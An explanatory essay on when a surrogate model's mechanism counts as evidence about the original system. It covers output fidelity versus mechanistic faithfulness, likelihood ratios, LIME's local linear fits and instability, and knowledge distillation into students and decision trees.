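# When a surrogate model's mechanism counts as evidence about the original

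## Surrogates, mechanisms and what matching outputs can show

A surrogate model is a model that people study in place of another system, the original, usually because the surrogate is easier to read or access. The original may be a classifier, a language model, an animal or a person. In machine learning, the surrogate is often a small decision tree, a list of rules or a short linear formula. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that researchers usually train the simple model to approximate a complex "teacher", and users then reason with the simple model instead of querying the teacher. Most such surrogates have to agree with the teacher only on a finite set of cases. Engineers build surrogates of larger models in much the same way, and *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) notes that these imitate only how the larger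 model maps inputs to outputs.

Much of the demand for surrogates comes from work on neural networks. A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule. The resulting numbers, called activations, go to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No programmer chooses the method the network ends up using, and it is hard to work out that method from millions or billions of weights.

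Sometimes researchers cannot access the weights at all. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies behind most widely used language models let outsiders see, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely next words. An outsider who wants to examine activations has to use a different model. Psychologists are in a similar position with people, and fit models to people's choices and response times.

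A surrogate can stand in for a single decision, as when the LIME method fits a linear model around one prediction, or for working parts of the original, as transcoders do inside a language model. In every case, people hope that what they find in the surrogate is also true of the original.

### Two programs that add

Suppose a sealed box takes two digits from 0 to 9 and displays their sum. The program inside might set a counter to the larger digit and then add 1 as many times as the smaller digit. For 3 + 4, the counter would start at 4 and pass through 5 and 6 to 7. Or the program might store all 100 sums in a table and look up the entry for 3 and 4. Both programs would give the same answer for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

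The table and the counting program differ in mechanism, meaning the intermediate steps, and the causal relations between them, by which a system gets from input to output. If the box contains the table and someone builds the counting program as its surrogate, the surrogate has perfect output fidelity, because its outputs match the original's on every input in a stated set. But it has almost no mechanistic faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reaches those outputs by the same steps as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises this worry about transcoders and compares them to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different steps.

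Researchers usually measure a surrogate's output fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI systems, cites 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original's. The accompanying online catalogue from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists accuracy, mean squared error and correlation among the common scores. When a surrogate covers a single prediction, researchers compute the score only on inputs near the one that produced that prediction. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to compute it.

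Claims of mechanistic faithfulness also need a stated level of description. A program that adds two digits by counting up from 0 takes more steps than one that counts up from the larger digit. The two programs have the same mechanism if it is described only as counting, but not if the description includes the starting point.

### Four kinds of claim

People use surrogates to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is an output claim, which is a claim about what answer the original gives to a question. Querying the original once settles a claim about a single question. When the claim covers a range of inputs, querying the original on a sample of them gives an error rate.

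A dependence claim is about which inputs matter. It is true if changing the input, with the others held fixed, changes the original's output. A surrogate with high output fidelity can still be wrong about dependence. If the box were tested only on doubles, such as 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, a surrogate that doubles the first digit and ignores the second would match every time, and anyone who read it would wrongly conclude that the second digit has no effect. The query 3 + 4 would expose the mistake. Anyone who can query the original freely can check a dependence claim, because it is only about how outputs vary with inputs. The DFKI catalogue lists a measure called internal fidelity, because a surrogate can predict as well as the original without the same reasoning. But one typical version compares the input features that count most in each model, which is a test of dependence, so our two adding programs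 would pass it.

A mechanism claim is true if the original has internal states that correspond to the surrogate's steps, and if changing one of those states alters the later ones as the surrogate predicts. If someone changes the counter from 5 to 6 while the counting program is adding 3 + 4, the answer should be 8. This test can't be run on the table program because it has no running total to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this kind of claim the goal of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computation to explain how the network transforms and combines information across its layers to produce behaviour.

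The most demanding claim is a goal claim, that a system selects its actions because they lead to a certain outcome and would change them if the route to that outcome changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this condition. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right would go left once it learned that the cheese had moved there. In the adding case, if a fault made the display show every sum one too high, neither program would compensate, but a child who noticed the fault and wanted the display to show the correct number would enter one less.

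Whether a system counts as adapting also depends on whether its design process is included. An installed thermostat does not adjust if someone turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

Chlenski and colleagues test, in order, for agreement on predictions, on which parts of the input drive those predictions, and on internal responses. These tests correspond closely to the first three of these claims. Passing an earlier test is necessary for most of the later claims, but how much it supports them is a matter of probability.

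### The evidence as a likelihood ratio

Let M be some step, such as counting, and suppose that the surrogate shows M. Two probabilities decide what this is worth: how probable it is that the surrogate would show M if the original uses M, and how probable if the original does not. The rule for updating belief is

odds after = odds before × P(surrogate shows M, given that the original uses M) ÷ P(surrogate shows M, given that it does not)

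How strongly finding M in the surrogate supports M in the original depends partly on how often the surrogate shows M when the original is doing something else. In this example, belief that the original uses M starts at 0.5, and the surrogate shows M with probability 0.9 when the original uses it. If the surrogate also shows M with probability 0.6 when the original is doing something else, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5, and finding M in the surrogate raises belief only to 0.6. If that second probability is 0.1, the ratio is 9 and belief rises to 0.9.

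| Shows M if the original uses it | Shows M if it does not | Ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 | Belief, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In Bayesian reasoning, the likelihood ratio captures everything the evidence contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives this from Bayes' theorem and adds that only the relative size of the probabilities matters, so 0.009 and 0.001 would support M exactly as strongly as 0.9 and 0.1. The classical school of statistics that goes back to Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects this principle.

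The second probability is harder to estimate because "the original does not use M" covers many hypotheses. Suppose the surrogate would show counting with probability 0.1 if the box holds a table, and with probability 0.8 if the box uses some third method that resembles counting. If the third method has a one-in-five share of the alternatives, the average is 0.24, the ratio drops from 9 to 3.75, and belief ends at 0.79 instead of 0.9. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) provides a real example of a third method. It found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by manipulating that helix, which is neither counting nor a plain table. An investigator who had considered only those two would have missed it.

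A recovery test estimates how likely a surrogate is to show mechanism M when the system it models has M and when it doesn't. Researchers fit the surrogate to systems whose mechanisms are known, some with M and some without, and count how often M appears in the surrogate for each group. These estimates apply to the original only to the extent that the known systems resemble it.

### Equal outputs leave the odds where they were

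Many surrogates learn from nothing but a record of the original's inputs and outputs. Call the record D. Let one hypothesis be that the box counts and the other that it uses a table. Both predict the same output for every input, so D is exactly as probable under one as under the other. The fitting procedure receives D and nothing else about the box. The probability of arriving at a particular surrogate S is therefore

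P(S given the hypothesis) = the sum, over every possible D, of P(S given D) × P(D given the hypothesis)

Both factors are the same under either hypothesis, so the sum is too, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. This holds no matter how large the record is, how readable the surrogate is, or how high its output fidelity is. Someone who gave counting a probability of 0.8 at the start still gives it 0.8 after a hundred matches out of a hundred.

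Philosophers of science call the general problem contrastive underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence can support rival theories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

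The argument requires that the hypotheses predict the same outputs, so an investigator can look for a difference in two ways. The first is to test inputs outside the original range, such as 12 + 5, which the counting program would still add correctly but for which the table has no entry. The second is to treat response time as part of the output, since a plain table takes the same time for every sum, while a counter takes longer when it has more steps.

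Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, gave thirty first graders all 21 addition problems with sums up to 5. The children made too few errors to analyse, so Suppes and Groen used response times to compare five counting models. In the best model, the child starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller, with a predicted time of 3.26 seconds plus 0.71 seconds per count. Yet they warned that a good fit did not show that children add this way. Response times rule out a plain lookup table, but a table model with suitable parameters for scanning time can make all the same behavioural predictions as the counting model.

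Researchers have long disagreed about whether adults solve small additions by counting or by retrieving the sums from memory. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts Groen and Parkman's finding that each extra unit in the smaller number added about 410 milliseconds to first graders' response times but only 20 to adults'. They judged 20 milliseconds too fast for counting and concluded that adults retrieve sums from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the view that adults do count when solving very small sums, quickly and without awareness. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still call the debate heated and interpret their own response times as favouring retrieval. Each side has had to say which pattern of response times would be incompatible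 with its mechanism, since a pattern compatible with both doesn't favour either.

When two explanations make exactly the same predictions, any preference between them comes from prior assumptions, usually about simplicity. The counting program takes a few lines and the table needs 100 entries, so one might favor counting, although the table might be more likely for a person who has drilled sums for years. Either choice may be reasonable, but the surrogate provides no evidence for it. Simplicity also does not always settle the choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny system that copies a single input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces every output, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally simple because swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged.

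### Three ways to break the tie

The first way to tell such programs apart is to compare their internal states. During 3 + 4 the counter's memory holds 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn, and the table program's does not. Olah remarks that if two sorting algorithms had to match in memory after every step, they would very likely be the same algorithm. Comparing only part of the internal state can mislead, though. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock face with 59 hours. Two kinds of network both learned to place the numbers on a circle. One then added the two angles, as the hand of a clock does. The other averaged the two points and worked out which slice of the disc the average fell in. Finding the circle was therefore not enough to identify a network's method. The difference showed in how the scores for possible answers, right or wrong,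 responded to small changes in each of the two inputs. Over a random sample of inputs and answers, these responses were almost perfectly symmetric in the slice network (99.4%) and far from symmetric in the clock network (33.4%).

Even then, whether two networks share a mechanism depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clock and slice networks both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

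We can observe people's internal mechanisms in much less detail. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a brain-imaging study, reports that a parietal region responds more strongly with age to the size of very small additions. This is consistent with counting that has become automatic, but it is less direct evidence than observing a running total would be.

An investigator can also intervene by changing an internal state and observing the result. In the two-node system, if the input is 0 and the investigator forces A to 1, the output becomes 1. The explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, so it fails. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves only the explanation that includes both nodes.

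Mechanisms are harder to identify in larger systems. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Both candidate algorithms they tried also passed the standard intervention test perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings onto the network. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not single one out either. These are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once. Still, several explanations can remain equally well supported even when an investigator can look inside a network and intervene on it, so the investigator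 has to check for this.

The remaining option is to learn how the original and the surrogate came about. Knowledge of the original changes the prior odds. The clock method has to multiply quantities derived from the two inputs, and a network can do this through attention, a component that controls how information from different input positions combines. Zhong and colleagues found the clock method in a network with ordinary attention and the slice method in one whose attention was held constant, so a network's design is a clue to its algorithm. Suppes and Groen looked for a similar clue in the classroom and reported that teachers did not seem to have taught the children the winning procedure.

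What we know about a surrogate affects the likelihood ratio. Suppes and Groen fitted five models to the response times, and all five were counting models, so the best-fitting one would count whether or not the children did. Which model fit best is evidence about where children start counting, if they count, but it has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether they count at all.

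## LIME: a linear model fitted around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a small linear model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to need only the classifier's outputs on queried inputs. In one of their examples, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" the highest probability of any label, 0.32, for a photograph of an acoustic guitar. LIME identified the fretboard as the part of the picture behind this label, and Ribeiro and his colleagues judged the mistake reasonable.

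### How LIME fits the surrogate

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies of the input by deleting random words or turning random patches grey. It runs the original model on every copy and weights each copy by how close it is to the input. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the original model's outputs from the presence or absence of each part, and the user reads off the coefficients.

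The fit solves a minimisation problem:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original, x is the input and G is a family of simple models, in this case linear ones. The loss L measures how badly a candidate surrogate g matches the original on the altered copies:

L(f, g, π) = the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The original receives the altered copy z itself, while the surrogate receives only z′, a list of 1s and 0s for the parts that are present or missing. The proximity kernel π sets the weight of each copy:

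π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the copy and the input, and σ is the kernel width, which the user chooses. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

The complexity penalty Ω keeps the surrogate readable by limiting it to at most K non-zero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for models within this limit and to infinity for all others. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME selects K parts with the lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. A coefficient of 0.2 for the fretboard would mean that, in the fitted model, showing the fretboard instead of a grey patch adds 0.2 to the probability of "electric guitar".

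The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

### A slope over a chosen neighbourhood

A simplified case shows what the coefficient measures. Let the original compute f(x) = x³, and let someone fit a straight line around x = 1, using equally weighted samples spread uniformly between 1 − h and 1 + h. If u = x − 1, then f = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The least-squares slope is the covariance of u and f divided by the variance of u. The terms 1 and 3u² drop out of the covariance by symmetry. The average of u² is h²/3 and the average of u⁴ is h⁴/5, so

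slope = (h² + h⁴/5) ÷ (h²/3) = 3 + 3h²/5

| h | Slope of the line | Line's prediction at x = 1 | R² over the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.006 | 1.01 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.73 |

R² is the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the line accounts for. The true slope at x = 1 is 3, while 5.4 is correctly the slope of the best line over the range from −1 to 3, where the curve is much steeper at the upper end. The line is also inaccurate at x = 1, the prediction it was meant to explain, where it gives 5 and the original gives 1.

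One program might compute x³ by multiplying x by itself twice, and another by taking the logarithm of x, tripling it and converting back. For h = 0.1, the fitted slope is 3.006 for both, though neither program stores or uses that number. The coefficient describes the function over a neighbourhood that the user chose, rather than any part of the program.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could find the words a model used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. They could read these models, so they knew which words each prediction used. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words for both types of model and both sets of reviews. This score falls when LIME misses a word but not when it wrongly includes one. It also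 doesn't measure whether LIME shows how the model combines the words. A logistic regression adds up contributions from all its words and a decision tree checks words one after another, but LIME gives the same kind of weighted list for both.

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled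 "wolf".

The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent evaluators. The sample was small, and the same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for part of the change. Still, the experimenters had built the classifier, so they knew that the explanations pointed to the input that mattered.

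The students did not learn how the classifier used the snow. It might have responded to brightness near the bottom of the picture or to the texture of snow, and a grey patch removes both. Replacing the snow with smooth white paper would help separate the two.

In another test, people acted on LIME's explanations. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Online workers with no training in machine learning marked such words for removal, and classifiers trained without those words did better on a separate collection of web pages about religion.

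### Features that disappear

For tables of numbers, LIME usually sorts the values of each input into four bins and records whether a sample falls in the same bin as the case it is explaining. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the resulting coefficients for an original that is itself linear. With many samples, their formula amounts to

coefficient of input j = slope of f in input j × (average of input j inside the bin − average outside it)

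where the averages use the kernel weights. An input that the original ignores has a slope of zero, so its coefficient is zero too, apart from sampling noise. But the factor in brackets differs between inputs. In their example, f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more inputs that have no effect. At a kernel width of 1 the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function depends equally strongly on both inputs. At a width of 0.53 the second coefficient vanished. This happens when the weighted samples centre on the middle of the bin, because the average inside then equals the average outside.

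They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the case being explained generally differs from the original's by an amount that more samples do not remove, as with the line that gave 5 instead of 1. Their proof leaves out the complexity penalty and uses a distance measure slightly different from LIME's default. A follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analysed the default version and confirmed that LIME ignores inputs that a linear original does not use. It also found artefacts that can mislead when the original divides the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

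*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found a similar theoretical result for images. For smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a patch resembles the sum of the patch's integrated gradients. These add up the original model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

### Different answers from run to run

Because LIME chooses its altered copies at random, two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a tumour classifier, with 1,000 samples per run and a limit of five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. The explanations varied more for a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that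 appear in either, so two lists of five that share two features score 0.25. For the top five features, the index averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another.

To fix this, they kept adding samples until the choice of each feature was statistically secure. With up to 100,000 samples, the two scores rose to 1.0 and 0.78. But in a theorem in *GLIME* (2023), the number of samples sufficient for a firm guarantee grows with 2 to the power 4d, where d is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor alone is about a trillion. The number also rises steeply as the kernel narrows. This is a worst-case bound, and many problems will need far fewer samples, but it means that explanations are hardest to estimate reliably with the narrow kernels that best capture local behaviour.

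More samples do not help to choose the kernel width. In the cubic example, unlimited samples give exactly 3.006 for one neighbourhood and exactly 5.4 for another. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as still under discussion, and as difficult or even impossible to make sensibly when nobody knows the shape of the original's decision surface.

Recent evaluations still find these weaknesses, to varying degrees. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compared LIME at its default width with two modified versions on medical and wine data, using three kinds of classifier. The default version's local errors were larger and varied more from case to case. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated each explanation ten times for models of energy systems. The explanations were very consistent for fault detection but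 varied more when a neural network predicted energy use for cases near the boundary between building types.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores surrogates on local R², on stability over repeated runs, and on whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Each score would be the same for both of our programs that compute x³. A high stability score does not guarantee a good local fit either, since the line for h = 2 becomes perfectly stable with enough samples.

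Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an explanation narrows down what the original could be computing. They call an explanation informative only if the functions consistent with it form a less complex set than the functions that were possible before. They measure a set's complexity by how well it can fit random labels. They prove that if we know only that the original is differentiable, even its exact slope at one point is uninformative. For instance, x³ and 3x − 2 have the same value and slope at x = 1, but equal 8 and 4 at x = 2.

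Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation to the original model's slope. A slope becomes informative if we know that the original has limited slope and curvature, or if the explanation comes with an assurance that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. Reporting the surrogate's error over the samples partly meets the second condition, though only for the points sampled. Developers can also build a classifier whose LIME explanation misdescribes it.

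### Rudin's objection and a reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to any use of a simpler model to explain a complex one. She argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it.

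Ribeiro and colleagues accept much of this. They say an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they aim only for fidelity near one input. This weakens the point about the 10%, because the user can query the original and measure the surrogate's error around that input.

Rudin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can match the original's outputs while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the race term may only have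 compensated for nonlinearity that the linear model could not fit.

LIME is less prone to this error because it can change one input without changing the others and run the original model on the result. However, many of its altered copies are off-distribution. Few real photographs look like one with half its patches greyed out, and the original may behave differently on such an image.

Rudin prefers to call these surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations, and she recommends using interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When such a model is available, nobody has to infer the original's mechanism from a surrogate.

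Oh (2024) replies in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that an approximation can produce knowledge if its users state its limits and test what it suggests. In the main example, from diabetes research, attention and attribution methods, which are related to LIME, indicated that a classifier of pancreatic tissue relied on unexpected cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with type 2 diabetes. That finding rests on the measurements, so it would hold even if the explanation had misrepresented the classifier. The example supports Oh's case that approximations can be useful, but it does not answer Rudin's point about what the original model computes.

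Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adds that simplified models in science have never had to be strictly true, and Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, asks only that a surrogate be "true enough". How true it must be depends on its use. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. A local surrogate can suggest the answer, and the bank can check it by rerunning the application with the higher figure. Neither the applicant nor the bank needs to know how the classifier combines income with the other inputs.

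### The claims a coefficient can support

LIME is unnecessary for an output claim about a single input. Its coefficients are most useful for dependence claims. If a coefficient stays large across runs and reasonable kernel widths, that is good evidence that the original model's output responds to that part of the input, on average across the altered copies.

A coefficient of zero is weaker evidence that a part has no effect. A feature's coefficient can vanish, as in Garreau and von Luxburg's example, and effects can also cancel. Suppose the original outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. If LIME weights all four combinations equally, both coefficients are zero, even though adding or removing either word always changes the output.

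If changing the snow changes the classifier's answer, the classifier cannot be examining only the animal. But these tests don't favor any one mechanism over others that give the same answers on all the altered copies, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

LIME is even less able to support claims about a system's goals, because it changes the system's inputs but not the results of its actions. Suppose a LIME coefficient shows that a low battery reading makes a robot vacuum turn towards its dock. A robot following a fixed rule could produce that coefficient, and so could one that would look for another way to recharge if the dock stopped working.

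## Distillation: a student trained on a teacher's outputs

Unlike LIME, which fits a new surrogate for each prediction, distillation trains a single surrogate (the student) to match the outputs of the original (the teacher) over a whole set of inputs. Engineers mostly use it to replace a large network with a smaller, faster one, and cognitive scientists use it to fit small networks to individual people. A student that people can read, such as a decision tree, can also serve as an explanation of the teacher.

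### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form. A classifier computes a number, the logit, for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ the sum, over all labels j, of exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for label i and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network is much more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. If the logits for these three labels were 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities would be:

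| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

At a temperature of 1, the two wrong labels have probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. At 4, the student also has to reproduce the difference between them, which reflects how the teacher generalises. The student minimises

loss = a × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − a) × H(y, q at temperature 1)

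where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the correct label, and a sets the balance between the two terms. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, minus the sum of p_i × log q_i over all labels, and for a given p it is smallest when q equals p. The factor T² is there because the gradients of the first term shrink in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels. They also showed that at high temperatures, if each model's logits average zero, the first term amounts to the squared difference between the two models' logits.

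In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. Another student was distilled without any pictures of 3s. After the researchers raised its bias towards the label "3", it classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. It could only have learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

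Hinton and colleagues define a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights produce it. The distillation loss accordingly compares the two models' outputs, not their intermediate steps, so a low loss is direct evidence only that the student's outputs match the teacher's.

### Trees grown from a network's answers

People were already fitting readable models to networks in the mid-1990s. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's answers. It expands the tree at the node with the highest value of

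(share of cases that reach the node) × (1 − the tree's fidelity on those cases)

so the tree grows where it can remove the most disagreement. When too few training examples reach a node, Trepan generates new cases and asks the network to classify them, so that at least 1,000 cases inform each test. A test can take a form such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests to keep it readable.

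| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree trained on the data | Trepan's accuracy | Trepan's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The branches of a decision tree trained on a network's outputs need not match anything in the network, because a decision tree represents every function as a series of tests. Suppose a network adds two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the sum is more than 1. A tree that tests one number at a time can divide the range of the first number into eight equal strips and use a different threshold for the second number in each. This takes seven tests to separate the strips and eight to apply the thresholds, 15 in all.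 If the inputs are spread evenly, the tree agrees with the network on 96.9% of them. The tree starts by testing whether the first number is above 0.5, but the network makes no such test. Using 80 strips would raise agreement to 99.7%, but the tree still would not add the two numbers.

Craven and Shavlik point out that Trepan could also be applied to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by finding the most similar stored examples. If that classifier and a network gave the same answers, Trepan would be equally likely to grow any given tree from either.

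Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, are explicit about the difference. They wanted a tree that mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". Each node in their tree has a filter, a set of learned weights for the pixels of an image, and takes the right-hand branch with probability

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b))

where x is the image, w is the filter, b is a bias, β controls how sharp the decision is, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the labels, and the tree answers with those of the leaf it is most likely to reach. The filters on the path to that leaf explain the answer. For instance, one filter separated 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8.

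A soft tree trained on the correct labels classified at most 94.45% of test digits correctly. Training it on a mixture of the labels and a network's predictions raised this to 96.76%, while the network reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network, much as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, so that the tree's filters explain the model that makes the decisions.

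A procedure that uses the network's internals can link a tree's branches more closely to the network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives such an algorithm, which assumes that the network's activations linearly encode each step along the tree's paths. Researchers can check that assumption in the network, whereas Trepan's branches imply nothing about activations.

### Students that fall short of their teachers

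Unlike a small tree, a student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle match it perfectly, since it could have the same weights. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that such students often fall well short. On the CIFAR-100 image set, student and teacher chose the same label for fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic training images. On a much easier digit task, agreement was over 99%.

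Training was the main obstacle to matching the teacher. In a simplified experiment, a student matched its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% only when the teacher's final weights made up at least 37.5% of the mixture used as the student's starting weights. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement on test images (77.1%, against 77.2% from random weights), although it made the student's activations slightly more similar to the teacher's.

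Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. Two models that are each correct on 90% of cases must agree on at least 80%, however they work, so a fidelity score needs a baseline like this one.

Later studies still find a gap between students and their teachers. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with the same architecture as their teacher never fully agreed with it, though higher agreement was associated with larger gains from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made language models agree more with their teachers, but that agreement correlated only weakly with performance.

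Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the internals of GPT2 with those of its distilled student, DistilGPT2. They disabled parts of each model while it continued a sequence of numbers, and measured how far its preference for the correct next number fell. Both models had attention heads that detected the numbers, moved them to the end of the text and helped to find the next one. But disabling the main number-detecting head reduced the preference by 88% in the student and only 33% in the teacher. Another of the teacher's heads had no counterpart in the student, and one student layer performed the functions of two teacher layers. The student was therefore fairly good evidence of the outline of the teacher's method, but not of how much the teacher depended on any one part.

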